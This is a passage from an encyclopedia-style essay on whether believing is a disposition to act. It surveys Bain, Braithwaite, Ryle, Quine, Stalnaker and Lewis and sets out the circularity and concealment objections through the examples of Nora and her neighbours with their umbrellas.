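# Beliefs and behaviour: why believing is not a disposition to act, and what can be inferred from what an agent does

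## Belief, action and disposition

To believe something, in the philosophical sense, is to take it to be true. People believe, for example, that this is the twenty-first century or that it will rain this afternoon. People care about one another's beliefs largely because beliefs affect what a person is likely to do. Since the nineteenth century, some philosophers have argued that believing something simply is being disposed to act in certain ways. Many others reject this, including some who agree that belief and conduct could never be entirely unconnected. This dispute in the philosophy of mind also bears on the practical question of how much an observer can learn about an agent's beliefs from what it does.

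Suppose Nora believes that it will rain this afternoon. When she goes out, she may take her umbrella, or she may leave it behind because she likes walking in the rain or because it is broken. A neighbour who sees her take it will conclude that she expects rain, and he will probably be right, but he would be rash to conclude that she doesn't expect rain if she leaves it. Her belief might be something inside her that helps cause her to take the umbrella, or it might be nothing more than her current disposition to take one in the right circumstances.

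### The terms of the question

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than people do in everyday speech, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). In conversation, "I believe it will rain" often signals that the speaker isn't sure. The philosophical term doesn't imply that the believer is unsure or has thought the matter over. In the phrase "the belief that p", the letter p stands for any statement, such as "it will rain".

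The noun "belief" has two uses that are easy to confuse. Nora's belief may be her believing, a condition of hers that began at breakfast and will end when she forgets the forecast or the sky clears. Or it may be what she believes, that it will rain, which her neighbour can also believe, her daughter can fear and a farmer can hope for. Most philosophers call the thing believed a proposition, roughly what a sentence expresses, so that "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. Hacker, in *Of the Ontology of Belief*, objects that small children and animals believe things to be so without believing propositions, since only language users can believe propositions. This dispute makes little difference here, because dispositionalism claims only that the believing is a disposition.

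At breakfast, Nora thinks that it will rain. By eleven she is arguing about an invoice and hasn't thought about the weather for two hours, but she still believes that it will rain. Philosophers call a belief occurrent while the person is thinking it, and standing, or dispositional, the rest of the time. One can accept this distinction without holding that believing is a disposition to act, although the word "dispositional" may suggest otherwise. For example, one can picture a standing belief as a record in memory that becomes active when something calls it up.

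Not every bodily movement is an action. If Nora slips on the step and her arm knocks the umbrella off its hook, her arm has moved, but she hasn't taken the umbrella. Hacker argues that all sorts of things do things, but only creatures with a two-way power, to do something or refrain from doing it, take action. In the right conditions a magnet must attract iron filings, whereas Nora can take the umbrella or leave it. Price (1969), in *The Dispositional Analysis*, explains the same distinction in terms of reasoning. Someone who believes that the bus will be crowded, and therefore gets to the station early, uses what he believes as a premise in working out what to do, and this makes his early start more than a series of bodily movements.

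The difference between bodily movement and action matters to anyone who wants to define belief by behaviour. If "behaviour" means bodily movement, such as the path of an arm through the air, the definition avoids mental terms but treats taking an umbrella as the same kind of event as knocking one down by accident. If it means action, the definition already relies on the ideas of choice and purpose.

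Speech is an awkward case. Saying "it's going to rain" is an action, and most dispositionalists count it as a sign of Nora's belief or even as part of it. But Price points out that she may merely be expressing her belief when she says this, whereas she draws a practical conclusion from it when she takes down the umbrella.

A disposition is a property that consists in what its bearer would do or undergo in given circumstances. A fragile glass, for example, would break if someone struck it, and it is fragile even if it never breaks. Philosophers call fragility a single-track disposition because it has one characteristic manifestation, breaking. Hardness is multi-track because it has several. In Hacker's example, a hard object resists deformation, scratches softer surfaces and makes a sound when something strikes it.

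On the usual account, which Price sets out, to ascribe a disposition is to assert a series of conditional statements. Calling a rubber band elastic means that if someone stretched it and let go, it would return to about its old length, that if they bent it and let go, it would return to about its old shape, and so on. The conditionals hold for a period, which may be short. Strong sunlight ruins a rubber band in a few days, and sealing wax is adhesive only while it is in the candle flame and for perhaps ten seconds afterwards. This suits beliefs rather well, since some are very brief. A motorist on a hot afternoon believes there is water on the road ahead, then realises a second or two later that it was a mirage.

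In everyday English, a person's disposition is a lasting trait of temperament, such as cheerfulness or irritability. Dispositionalists about belief need a wider notion that also covers inanimate things such as glass and sealing wax. Hacker doubts that this notion can be applied to human beings without argument, and he may be right, but a critic who relies only on the everyday sense has not addressed the dispositionalists' view.

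### Three claims about belief and conduct

Discussions of belief and action often run together three claims, which differ a good deal in strength:

- The connection claim: beliefs are necessarily connected with what an agent does or would do.
- The translation claim: every statement about what someone believes has an exact equivalent in statements about behaviour.
- The identity claim: believing that p is identical with a disposition to act.

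Few people deny the connection claim in every form. Hacker thinks the identity claim is plainly false, but he accepts several links between belief and action. He accepts that what people say and do is the criterion by which others tell what they believe, that beliefs explain actions, and that people can give what they believe as a reason for acting. Nora, for example, can give "it will rain" as her reason for taking the umbrella. These links don't look accidental, as a link between being a banker and carrying an umbrella might be. It would be hard to recognise something as a belief if it would make no difference to what a person said, did or thought in any circumstances.

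According to the translation claim, "Nora believes that it will rain" means the same as some long list of sentences about how she would behave in various circumstances, none of which mentions her beliefs, wants or feelings. One reason to want such a list is that it would show how a purely physical creature can have beliefs, since behaviour is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes defending physicalism, the view that everything including the mind is wholly physical, as one of the main reasons philosophers took an interest in theories of belief between the 1960s and the 1980s.

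The identity claim is about what believing is, and it doesn't require a translation. Water is H₂O, yet people talked about water for centuries without meaning anything about hydrogen. Similarly, a philosopher could hold that Nora's believing is a disposition to act while admitting that no sentence about her behaviour has the same meaning as "Nora believes that it will rain". So an argument that refutes the translation claim may not refute the identity claim, and critics of dispositionalism sometimes miss this.

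The connection claim can be true even if the other two are false, as a comparison with debt shows. Owing someone ten pounds is necessarily connected with an action, because a debt is a debt of ten pounds only if paying ten pounds would discharge it. But owing the money is not a disposition to pay it, and no list of the things a debtor would do is equivalent to the statement that he owes it.

One coherent view is enough to show that belief can be necessarily connected to action without being a disposition to act. Suppose that Nora believes it will rain by having an inner record with that content, and that a record counts as a belief only if she can draw on it in deciding what to do. Her belief then necessarily bears on what she would do. But the belief is her having the record in that role, not her readiness to take an umbrella, which arises only when the record combines with a wish to stay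 dry. With a wish to get wet, she would have acted differently on the same record, so no description of her conduct alone is equivalent to the statement that she has the record.

This is a version of representationalism, the view that believing requires an inner representation of p used in the way characteristic of belief. One can find it coherent without accepting it. Being able to draw on a record is itself dispositional, as a dispositionalist will probably point out, but a disposition to use something in reasoning is not by itself a disposition to act. Interpretationism, the view that a system has the beliefs and desires whose attribution best predicts or makes sense of its behaviour, also ties belief to behaviour without equating each belief with a separate disposition.

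### The view and its defenders

Behavioural dispositionalism is the strictest form of the identity claim. It holds that believing that p is nothing more than being disposed to behave in certain ways. It developed in opposition to the older view that belief involves a distinctive feeling. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what distinguishes believing something from merely having the idea of it. He answered that the believer has a special feeling, which he called force, vivacity or firmness and admitted he could not properly describe. The psychologist William James had got no further in describing it by 1890, when he wrote that belief "feels like itself".

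In 1859 the psychologist Alexander Bain wrote that belief "has no meaning except in reference to our actions". He thought belief plays a role when an action is a means to an end, and his simplest examples were animals. A thirsty animal with water at its lips drinks without needing to believe anything. When an animal runs towards a distant brook, the running does not itself relieve its thirst. Bain thought the animal keeps running because it believes the glitter it sees is a sign of water.

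Engel (2005), in *Belief as a Disposition to Act*, traces the idea into American pragmatism. Charles Sanders Peirce knew Bain's definition of belief as "that upon which a man is prepared to act", and he considered pragmatism scarcely more than a corollary of it. Peirce insisted that such a habit consists in what a person would do, not in what he has done. Nora, for example, can believe that it will rain even if she stays indoors all day. But Engel doubts that Peirce was defining belief by behaviour, because the effects of belief that chiefly interested Peirce were further beliefs. Bain himself wavered. In a later book he described belief as a disposition to follow out a sequence one has experienced before "and to expect the result", and expecting a result is hardly outward behaviour.

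R. B. Braithwaite stated the view more precisely in a paper of 1932–33. On his analysis, Nora believes that it will rain if she entertains the proposition and is disposed to act as if it were true. By "entertains" he meant only that she understands a sentence expressing the proposition. A neighbour who entertains the same proposition but lacks the disposition does not believe it. This answers Hume's question without appealing to an indescribable feeling.

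Braithwaite's requirement that the believer entertain the proposition excludes some people who merely act as if it were true. Price observes that for ages many people acted as if a diet rich in vitamins were good for them, but they could not have believed this, because nobody had the concept of a vitamin. The phrase "as if p were true" suggests that p is false or that the person is pretending. Braithwaite intended neither, but it is harder to explain what the phrase does mean without referring to belief. Price then discusses a more radical theory, on which believing p is just being disposed to act as if p were true, provided that the person has the proposition in mind at least sometimes. Braithwaite had allowed that there are occurrent feelings of belief, though none in cases of complete conviction, and Price reports that Braithwaite's opinions later changed a good deal.

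Gilbert Ryle made the dispositional account prominent with *The Concept of Mind* (1949). His example is a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater readily tells himself and others that it is thin, agrees with those who say so, objects when someone denies it and infers what follows from it. He is also "prone to skate warily, to shudder, to dwell in the imagination on possible disasters". Like hardness and unlike fragility, the belief shows itself in many ways rather than one.

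However, Ryle's list includes more than behaviour. A shudder isn't an action in the sense given above, and other people can't see the skater imagining his own drowning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ryle as "arguably" one of the philosophers who count dispositions to think and feel as part of believing, a position this report calls broad dispositionalism. Objections to a purely behavioural theory may therefore not apply to his view.

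W. V. Quine wrote that a belief, "in the best and clearest case, is a bundle of dispositions". The dispositions vary with the belief. Quine mentions dispositions to pay lip service, accept a wager, take precautions, book a passage and tidy the front room. Nora's bundle might include dispositions to take the umbrella, bring in the washing and bet a pound on rain. The qualification "in the best and clearest case" leaves room for beliefs that fit the description less well, such as opinions about remote history that nobody will ever have occasion to act on.

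Ruth Barcan Marcus was still defending an account of this kind in 1990, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names her and Braithwaite as prominent advocates of the traditional dispositional approach. An ordinary case illustrates the dispositions it lists for that approach. If Nora believes that it will rain, she will agree that it will when asked, provided that she understands the question and wants to be frank. She will show surprise if the afternoon stays dry. She will accept a further conclusion once shown that it follows, for instance that the cricket pitch will be wet. She will also rely on the coming rain in carrying out her plans. One can perhaps sum this up as being disposed to act as though it is going to rain.

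These writers hold different views. Bain's 1859 remark that belief has no meaning except in reference to action could be only a strong form of the connection claim. Braithwaite and Quine say what a belief is, or what it is in the clearest cases. Ryle argued that the verb "believe" signifies a tendency and never an occurrence, which is closer to the translation claim because it concerns the meaning of a word.

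### What speaks for the view

People keep their beliefs when they are not thinking about them. Price had believed for many years, on his teachers' authority, that Rome was founded in 753 BC, though for nearly all of that time he was thinking about something else. If believing were a mental event, he would have lost the belief whenever his thoughts moved on, and everyone would lose most or all of their beliefs on falling asleep. A disposition can persist through sleep, just as a glass remains fragile while it sits in a cupboard.

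The fact that we have beliefs while asleep is a good argument against the theory that believing is always a conscious event, but a weaker argument that beliefs are dispositions to act. Price notes that a follower of Hume can accept this fact and explain these beliefs as dispositions to have the feeling of belief when the subject comes up. Beliefs could also persist through sleep as records stored in memory.

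People also find out what others believe by listening to what they say and watching what they do, and when the two conflict they tend to trust the deeds. Price describes a man who maintains that nobody can do a good day's work without a good night's sleep, yet repeatedly stays up playing bridge until half past one before a heavy day. His friends will suspect that he doesn't really believe it. People can even catch themselves out in this way. Someone who is quite sure that a friend will return a valuable book may still write his name and address on the flyleaf before lending it. If deeds can count against words in this way, even against what people tell themselves, it is tempting to conclude that belief is a matter of deeds.

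Hacker replies that we also find out that someone is in pain from what he says and does, and that this doesn't make being in pain a disposition. The comparison won't persuade a thoroughgoing behaviourist, who would say the same of pain as of belief. For everyone else it exposes a gap in the argument, because the way we find out about something need not be what it consists in.

The argument from observation also has an awkward consequence for how people know their own beliefs. If believing is a disposition to act, it seems that Nora must discover her beliefs by generalising from her past conduct, as she would discover that she is timid. Price admits that this may be rather disturbing. People certainly don't learn what they believe this way. When asked whether she thinks it will rain, Nora looks at the sky or recalls the forecast rather than reviewing her past use of umbrellas.

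Attributing a belief seems to require little knowledge of what goes on inside the believer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alien, Rudolfo, who arrives in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. His actual and potential behaviour is entirely normal by human standards, but nobody knows what goes on in his head. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if he turned out to lack the inner representations that representationalists require. Those who share this intuition will think that the pattern of behaviour is what matters fundamentally, and that representations matter only so far as they produce it. But we attribute beliefs to Rudolfo because of a whole life of sensible behaviour, so the case does little to show that his belief about field goals is one disposition, or one bundle of them, that could be told apart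 from the rest. Interpretationists can accept the case just as readily.

Beliefs and dispositions can both explain behaviour. Nora took the umbrella because she believed that it would rain, and the glass broke because it was fragile. Both explanations cite something that was true of Nora or the glass beforehand. Hacker thinks this likeness is superficial, because explaining a man's outburst by his irritability presents it as typical of him, whereas explaining Nora's action by her belief gives the consideration on which she acted. She can justify taking the umbrella by pointing out that it is going to rain, but not by pointing out that she is the sort of person who takes umbrellas.

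A dispositionalist can reply that the coming rain, the consideration on which Nora acted, is what she believes, while the dispute is about her believing it. Her believing it could still be a disposition to treat the coming rain as a reason for doing things. This reply may well save the claim that believing is a disposition. But treating something as a reason is neither a bodily movement nor any particular kind of action, so a theory that relies on this notion no longer describes belief in terms of behaviour alone.

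## Why a single belief fixes no course of action

A strict behavioural dispositionalist has to describe how Nora would outwardly behave without mentioning her beliefs, desires or feelings, so he cannot say that she treats the coming rain as a reason. The best-known objection to his view is that no such description fits everyone who believes that rain is coming.

### The circularity objection

Suppose that Nora and three of her neighbours all believe that it will rain this afternoon. They differ in what else they want and believe:

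| | Wants above all | Also believes | On going out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | to stay dry | that her umbrella works | takes the umbrella |
| Tom | to feel the rain on his face | that his umbrella works | leaves it at home |
| Meera | to stay dry | that her umbrella is broken | wears a raincoat |
| Leo | to sell tickets for an open-air play | that an umbrella would put customers off | leaves it at home and tells everyone it will stay dry |

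All four act sensibly given what they believe, but it is hard to find an outward disposition that they share. Only Nora is disposed to pick up an umbrella. A disposition to keep the rain off would include Meera but not Tom, and a disposition to say "yes" when asked whether it will rain would leave out Leo. Defining someone who believes it will rain as anyone disposed to take an umbrella, wear a raincoat or go out with neither would also include people who expect sunshine.

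Hacker makes the same point by contrasting beliefs with character traits. If we know that a man is irascible, we know roughly how he is liable to react, but we can know that he believes it will rain and have no idea what he will do about it. Depending on his goals, he may bring in the deckchairs or leave them out, and he may tell the truth or lie if someone asks him about the weather.

The obvious repair is to add conditions. If Tom wanted above all to stay dry and believed that his umbrella would keep the rain off, he would take it, and the same goes for the other three. But these conditions contain the words "wanted" and "believed". Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows:

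1. A behavioural analysis of believing that p has to state what the believer would do in various outward circumstances, without mentioning beliefs, desires or feelings.
2. What a believer would do in any outward circumstances depends on what else she believes and wants.
3. So for any outward disposition that the analysis might name, someone could believe that p and lack it.
4. The only way to deal with such people is to add conditions about what the believer wants and what else she believes.
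5. With these conditions added, the analysis mentions the very attitudes it was supposed to eliminate.

Defining beliefs as dispositions to act leads to a circle. Suppose a dispositionalist defines believing that it will rain as being disposed to take an umbrella if one wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep off rain. The dispositionalist must also define believing that umbrellas keep off rain. In terms of outward behaviour, that is also being disposed to take an umbrella if one wants to stay dry, but only if one believes that it will rain. Each belief appears in the definition of the other, and a definition of wanting to stay dry would need both.

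The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection back at least to 1957, when Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, defended a version of Franz Brentano's thesis that psychological attitudes, unlike anything merely physical, can have objects that don't exist. A man can't shoot a tiger unless there is a tiger to shoot, but he can believe that there are tigers in India whether or not there are any. A definition of believing in purely physical terms would refute the thesis, so Chisholm looked for the most promising candidate. He settled on expectation, which seemed simple enough to define even for a dog waiting for its food. He tried defining it as a bodily state that would be fulfilled if and only if the expected event happened, or disrupted if and only if it didn't. Fulfilment might be a kind of reinforcement, and disruption a kind of shock.

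Chisholm then applied this definition to Jones, who expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. If Jones meets her but takes her for someone else, his state may not be fulfilled, so the definition needs a clause about whom he takes her to be. If he meets her there but believes he is at the bus terminal, he may be surprised to see her, so the definition needs a clause about where he believes he is. If he isn't looking for her, or has something more pressing to do, her absence may not disturb him, so the definition needs clauses about what he is looking for and what he wants. Each added clause uses the kind of word that the definition was supposed to avoid. These failures don't prove that no definition could succeed, and Chisholm allowed that someone might yet find one for the simple expectancies of infants and animals.

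Peter Geach made a related objection in *Mental Acts*, also in 1957, to Ryle's example of a gardener who expects rain and so leaves the watering can in the toolshed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings. Place, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to Ryle, quotes Geach's reply that this looks like rain-expecting behaviour only because we assume the gardener wants the garden to flourish. A discontented servant who wanted to ruin it would act differently. Geach's other example is Samuel Johnson, who did penance in Uttoxeter market-place and may have begun by standing bareheaded until a threatened shower fell on him. Johnson would then have been expecting rain, but nobody could have told this from his conduct without knowing that he wished to do penance.

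The objection is aimed at the translation claim, but it also counts against the identity claim if the disposition is one to outward behaviour. If the four neighbours share no such disposition, then believing that it will rain, which they do share, can't be one. A dispositionalist could say that each neighbour's believing is a different disposition, but he would then have to explain what makes all four cases of believing the same thing.

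Making the list of dispositions longer doesn't help either. According to *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, it seems impossible to list all the dispositions that go with a belief without circularity. The same is true of personality traits, since nobody can say in full how a smart person is disposed to think and act. This comparison partly favours the dispositionalist. Being smart is presumably a disposition if any trait is, so believing could be one too, even if we can't spell it out in other terms.

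### Belief and desire as a pair

Place uses Ohm's law to argue that the objection is not decisive. The current in a wire depends on both the voltage between its ends and its resistance, so one can't predict it from either alone. Twelve volts will drive three amperes through a resistance of four ohms, but only one ampere through twelve ohms. Resistance is still considered a dispositional property. In the same way, a belief might be a disposition whose effects depend on the desires that accompany it.

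The comparison with electrical resistance is a good reply to anyone who argues that beliefs can't be dispositions because they lead to action only in combination with desires. But it doesn't rescue the behavioural analysis, because an account of belief would have to mention desire, just as an account of resistance has to mention voltage. An electrician can measure voltage without knowing the resistance, but no instrument measures desires, so it is hard to work out people's beliefs from their choices.

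Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 how one might define a belief by its part in such a combination. In his example, which Engel discusses, a chicken refuses a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Refusing the caterpillars saves the chicken from an upset stomach if they are poisonous, but makes it miss a good dinner if they are edible. Ramsey proposed that any set of actions that is useful if and only if p might be called a belief that p.

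We can take for granted what is useful to a chicken, but people want different things. Engel notes that leaving the umbrella at home is a failure for someone who wants to stay dry but a success for someone who wants to dance in the rain. So what a person believes has to be the condition that would make her actions succeed whatever she wanted.

Robert Stalnaker turned this idea into two definitions in *Inquiry* (1984). A person wants something if she is disposed to do what would tend to bring it about, supposing that her beliefs are true. She believes that p if she is disposed to do what would tend to fulfil her desires, whatever they are, supposing that p and the rest of her beliefs are true. Taking the umbrella would keep Nora dry if it rained and the umbrella worked, and leaving his behind would get Tom wet if it rained. Leo's case is harder, because his lie would help to sell tickets whether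 it rained or not. His belief shows only in what he would do if he wanted something else, such as to keep the scenery dry, which is why the definition includes "whatever they are".

Because Stalnaker's definition refers to the agent's other beliefs, it also handles a case that defeats a simpler definition. Braithwaite suggested in 1946 that a man believes that p if he does what would tend to satisfy his desires if p is true and would not if p is false. Chisholm objected that some people have gone over Niagara Falls wishing to survive and believing, correctly, that the water at the bottom is deep. Going over the falls had no tendency to satisfy their wish, so on Braithwaite's definition they didn't have the belief. Stalnaker's definition depends on what would have happened if all their beliefs had been true. They presumably also believed that deep water would make the fall survivable, and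 if that had been true, they would have lived.

The two definitions refer to each other, so neither can be applied alone. Together they restrict what an agent could believe and want, as two equations restrict two unknowns, but not enough to settle the answer. If Tom leaves his umbrella at home, he may believe it will rain and want to get wet, or believe it will stay dry and want to keep his hands free. Stalnaker recognised this and added a condition about causes, roughly that in normal conditions people believe something because it is true.

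The definitions also seem to have the odd consequence that anyone who believes that two and two make four believes every other truth of arithmetic. Truths of arithmetic hold in every possible situation, so no action would satisfy a desire if one of them were true but fail to satisfy it if another were. Stalnaker accepted this consequence and tried to explain mathematical ignorance as ignorance of what sentences mean.

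His account keeps a necessary connection between belief and action, but it gives up the idea that each belief has its own disposition, one that we could describe without mentioning what else the person believes and wants.

### Defining all the attitudes at once

One can also remove all the mental words from the definitions at once. Ramsey devised a way to do this for the theoretical terms of science, and David Lewis applied it to the mind in a 1972 paper. The method starts from commonplaces about how mental states relate to one another, to what happens to people and to what people do. One joins them into one long sentence, replaces each mental term with a variable, and says that there are states related in just this way.

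A small version for the umbrella case needs only three states. Let R be believing that it will rain, U believing that one's umbrella will keep the rain off, and D wanting to stay dry. The commonplaces are these:

- A forecast of rain within earshot typically causes R.
- Staying dry under one's umbrella on earlier occasions typically causes U.
- Catching a chill after a soaking typically causes D.
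- People in all three states typically take an umbrella when they go out.
- People who lack any one of the three typically leave it at home.

Now replace R, U and D with the variables x, y and z, and let T(x, y, z) stand for the whole list. The definition is then:

N believes that it will rain = there are states x, y and z such that T(x, y, z), and N is in x.

A definition of wanting to stay dry is the same except that N is in z. Lewis also required that only one set of states fit the description, or come near enough to fitting it. Tom, who never takes an umbrella, counts as believing that it will rain because he is in x and y but not in z. The definition avoids circularity because it introduces all three states together and describes them by their causes and effects. This is a form of functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a pain because of its typical causes and effects.

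The clauses about what causes the states are needed to distinguish the belief about rain from the wish to stay dry. If the list contained only the two clauses about taking umbrellas, x, y and z would all have the same role.

A serious version would need far more than five clauses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several causal relations that philosophers often treat as characteristic of belief. For example, looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that it is red, and thinking about premises one accepts typically causes belief in what plainly follows from them. A strict behaviourist would also want the word "take", which describes an action, replaced with a description of bodily movements. It is doubtful that anyone could supply one for every way of taking an umbrella.

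With Lewis's method, too, belief is necessarily connected with action, since a state without this role wouldn't be the belief that it will rain. The method also gives physicalists a way to specify mental states without using mental terms, which they had hoped to get from behaviourism. But it treats believing that it will rain as being in state x, quite possibly a brain state, rather than as a disposition to act, and x alone leads to no particular action. The definition also includes the causes of x, whereas dispositionalists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat only a belief's effects as part of what it is. Traditional dispositional accounts had largely gone out of fashion by the time philosophers were widely discussing this kind of analysis.

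### Beliefs that do not show in conduct

The other standard objection concerns people whose beliefs have little or no effect on their behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three examples: a recently paralysed person, a Muscovite in 1937 and an American who rarely leaves home. Some are stronger objections than others.

A woman who has just become completely paralysed may believe that it will rain, but she can't take an umbrella, bring in the washing or tell anyone. A dispositionalist can say that she would do these things if her paralysis healed. But does she have this disposition now, or would she acquire it by healing? A glass wrapped in padding is still fragile, because removing the padding changes nothing in the glass. A steel pan isn't fragile, even though it would break if someone could turn it into glass. The paralysed woman seems more like the padded glass, since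 healing would change her nerves and muscles but not her belief about the weather. However, we can say this only because we already know what she believes and that healing wouldn't change it, and we can't learn either of these things from her outward behaviour.

A Muscovite in 1937 believes that Stalin's purges are wrong and takes care that nobody finds out. He might speak up if the political climate changed, but by then he might have grown used to silence, or the change might alter his opinion as well as his caution. Engel illustrates this problem with an imaginary glass that stops being fragile as soon as something strikes it. He compares it to a man who believes that spiders are awful but becomes disposed to believe the opposite as soon as he meets one. Philosophers call such dispositions "finkish". Before he meets a spider, the man does believe that spiders are awful, but we would get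 his belief wrong if we judged it by what he would do on meeting one.

Stalnaker's definitions account for the Muscovite's silence, since keeping quiet would satisfy his wish to survive if critics of the regime were in danger. But it would satisfy that wish whether the purges were right or wrong. As with Leo, one has to ask what he would do if he wanted other things, and he may never do anything that shows the answer. Broad dispositionalists can reply more easily that his belief consists at least as much in what he silently says to himself and the disapproval he privately feels, but then they no longer describe belief in outward terms.

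The American homebody believes that there is at least one church in Nice and will probably never use this belief. Her case is the least troublesome for dispositionalists, because she would say yes if asked, and would look for a church if she were in Nice and wanted to attend a service. Hacker discusses a similar belief, that Kublai Khan had a Nestorian Christian wife, and objects that answering one question about it doesn't amount to a tendency. He is right if a tendency is something a person often does. But a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and dispositionalists only need belief to be a disposition in that sense.

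Hilary Putnam's article *Brains and Behavior* (1963) contains the best-known attempt to describe a mental state without any disposition to show it, though it concerns pain rather than belief. Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans", who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but who have trained themselves never to wince or cry out. They will still say calmly that they are in pain. He then imagined people who don't even admit to having pains, and whose children are born already sharing their values, so that no one shows pain at any stage of life. If such people are possible, being in pain is not a disposition to behave as people in pain usually do. A behaviourist can reply that they would cry out if they stopped valuing self-control. That may be true, but the reply refers to what they value, so the circularity objection applies again.

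It is unclear how much of this applies to belief. Complete concealment may be easier to imagine for belief than for pain. Hacker observes that hiding anxiety requires suppressing its natural expression, while hiding a belief does not. But pain is a feeling, and we can imagine someone having it whatever he is disposed to do. It is harder to imagine someone believing that it will rain if the belief makes no difference to anything else about him.

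Engel considers Galen Strawson's suggestion that there could be creatures whose beliefs had no effect, even potentially, on their behaviour. He replies that it is unbelievable that someone could have a belief that neither caused nor was caused by any other mental state. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out such creatures. A creature's belief that it will rain might lead to further beliefs, hope and surprise without any disposition to outward behaviour.

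### Acting as if p without believing it

People can also behave as a believer would without having the belief. Hacker points out that a prudent Russian under Stalin would make it a rule to talk and behave as though Stalin were kind, whatever he privately thought. People typically resolve to act as if something were so when they don't believe it. A scientist may act as if a hypothesis is true to show that it is false. Engel also mentions pretence, make-believe and lies. Betting isn't a reliable sign of belief either, since a man may tend to bet on horses with pretty names without believing that they will win.

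A dispositionalist can reasonably reply to most of these examples that pretence has limits. The man who praises Stalin at work may say something different to his wife at night, and the scientist will drop the hypothesis when the experiment is over. Their dispositions as a whole differ from a real believer's, even if their conduct so far doesn't. But to specify when the difference would show, the dispositionalist needs a condition like "when he believes that nobody is listening and no longer fears arrest", which mentions a belief and a fear.

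Foxes act as if protein were nutritious, and rabbits act as if vegetable vitamins were good for them, and neither is pretending. Hacker allows that higher animals have beliefs, but he thinks it absurd to ascribe these beliefs to foxes and rabbits. Braithwaite could exclude them because he required the believer to entertain the proposition, but a purely behavioural theory can't appeal to that requirement. Stalnaker's definitions may avoid this problem. A fox wants meat, not nourishment as such, and eating gets it meat whether or not protein is nutritious, so its behaviour gives no reason to ascribe a belief about nutrition. Ramsey's chicken is closer to a believer, because it avoids the caterpillars as a result of what happened when it ate them.

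### Other things being equal

Dispositionalists can reply that their critics demand too much precision. Matches are disposed to light when struck, even though wet ones may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Nancy Cartwright's point that even respectable claims in physics often hold only when all else is equal. So perhaps believing that it will rain disposes people to take umbrellas, other things being equal, and Tom, Leo and the paralysed woman are exceptions.

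This is convincing for the paralysed woman. Paralysis interferes with almost everything a person is disposed to do, and a doctor can describe it without mentioning her beliefs, just as we can say what is wrong with a wet match without mentioning its disposition to light.

Appealing to "other things being equal" is much less convincing for Tom. He likes rain, and he left his umbrella at home partly because he believed it would rain. Nothing interfered with that belief. Treating him as an exception assumes that people normally want to stay dry and that a liking for rain is a disturbance. For many beliefs, there is no normal desire to assume. If someone believes that the bus leaves at noon, what she will do, other things being equal, depends on whether she wants to catch it. Exceptions alone don't refute a dispositional account, but the phrase "other things being equal" can't replace the desires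 and other beliefs that the analysis left out.

### Whether belief explains the readiness to act

A dispositionalist who speaks of acting "as if p" also has to say what this phrase means. Hacker argues that we can explain it only as acting as if one believed that p, which is no use in explaining what belief is. Someone who walks across a room isn't acting as if the laws of gravity were true in any sense that helps the dispositionalist. Nor does it help to say that acting as if p is acting as if one took the supposed fact that p as one's reason, since according to Hacker that is also acting as if one believed that p.

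Ramsey and Stalnaker can instead say that to act as if p is to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if p were true. This definition mentions desires and perhaps other beliefs, but not the belief that p, so it avoids the circle that Hacker describes. However, it brings back the problem of the walker. A toddler can walk across the room to get what she wants only if gravity keeps her feet on the floor, so by this definition she would seem to believe something about gravity. A defender could accept this or count only the conditions that the toddler takes into account, although taking a condition into account is very close to believing that it holds.

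Hacker also thinks dispositionalists get the order of explanation wrong. Someone who feels disposed to meet a friend off the 12.53 has that disposition because he believes the friend is arriving on it. Nora is ready to take her umbrella because she believes it will rain. Nothing explains itself, so if her belief explains her readiness, the belief can't consist in that readiness.

In Molière's *Le Malade imaginaire*, a doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means the power to put people to sleep. Geach compared Ryle's explanations with the doctor's. Place replies that opium's power can explain why a particular patient fell asleep, and that the doctor's answer is empty only because he was explaining the power itself. Similarly, a dispositionalist can explain why Nora took her umbrella by mentioning her disposition to take it, but can't explain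 why she had the disposition by mentioning it again. Yet "because she believes that it will rain" also seems a good explanation of why she had the disposition.

The dispositionalist can reply that Nora's belief is a much broader disposition than her readiness to take an umbrella. A glass would break if it fell off this shelf because it is fragile, and this explanation is informative because being fragile involves more than being liable to break in that one fall. Similarly, Nora's readiness to take an umbrella might be one result of a broad disposition that would also lead her, given other desires, to bring in the washing or cancel a picnic.

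This answers the argument about any single readiness, but one can still ask why Nora has the whole collection of dispositions. Her believing that it will rain can explain the collection only if it is something further that produces them, as on Lewis's account. If her believing is just the collection, the explanation must be something else, such as the forecast she heard at breakfast. The dispositions appeared together when she heard the forecast, and they will probably vanish together if the sky clears. That suggests they have a common cause inside her, but it doesn't settle whether her believing is that cause or just the collection.

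## Predicates of beliefs, predicates of actions and predicates of both

Nora's belief that it will rain may be true, and she may be prompt in taking her umbrella. It would be hard to understand someone who called her belief prompt or her taking the umbrella true. A predicate is what we say of a thing, such as "true" or "prompt", and a sentence that applies a predicate to the wrong kind of thing is a category mistake. Unlike an ordinary falsehood, a category mistake is still puzzling when we deny it. If the 9.15 train wasn't punctual, it was presumably late, but "Nora's belief wasn't punctual" is as puzzling as "Nora's belief was punctual".

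By this test, many common predicates fall into three groups:

| Apply to | Predicates | In place | Out of place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | true, false, probable | "Nora's belief that it will rain is true." | "Nora's walk to the station was true." |
| Actions | prompt, effective, skilful, interrupted | "The plumber's repair was prompt and skilful." | "Nora's belief that it will rain is skilful." |
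| Both | reasonable, confused, foolish, justified, hasty | "It was foolish of Leo to believe the advertisement, and foolish of him to send the money." | |

Some predicates seem to belong to more than one group in the table, often because "a belief" can mean what someone believes, her believing it or her coming to believe it.

### Truth and what a person believes

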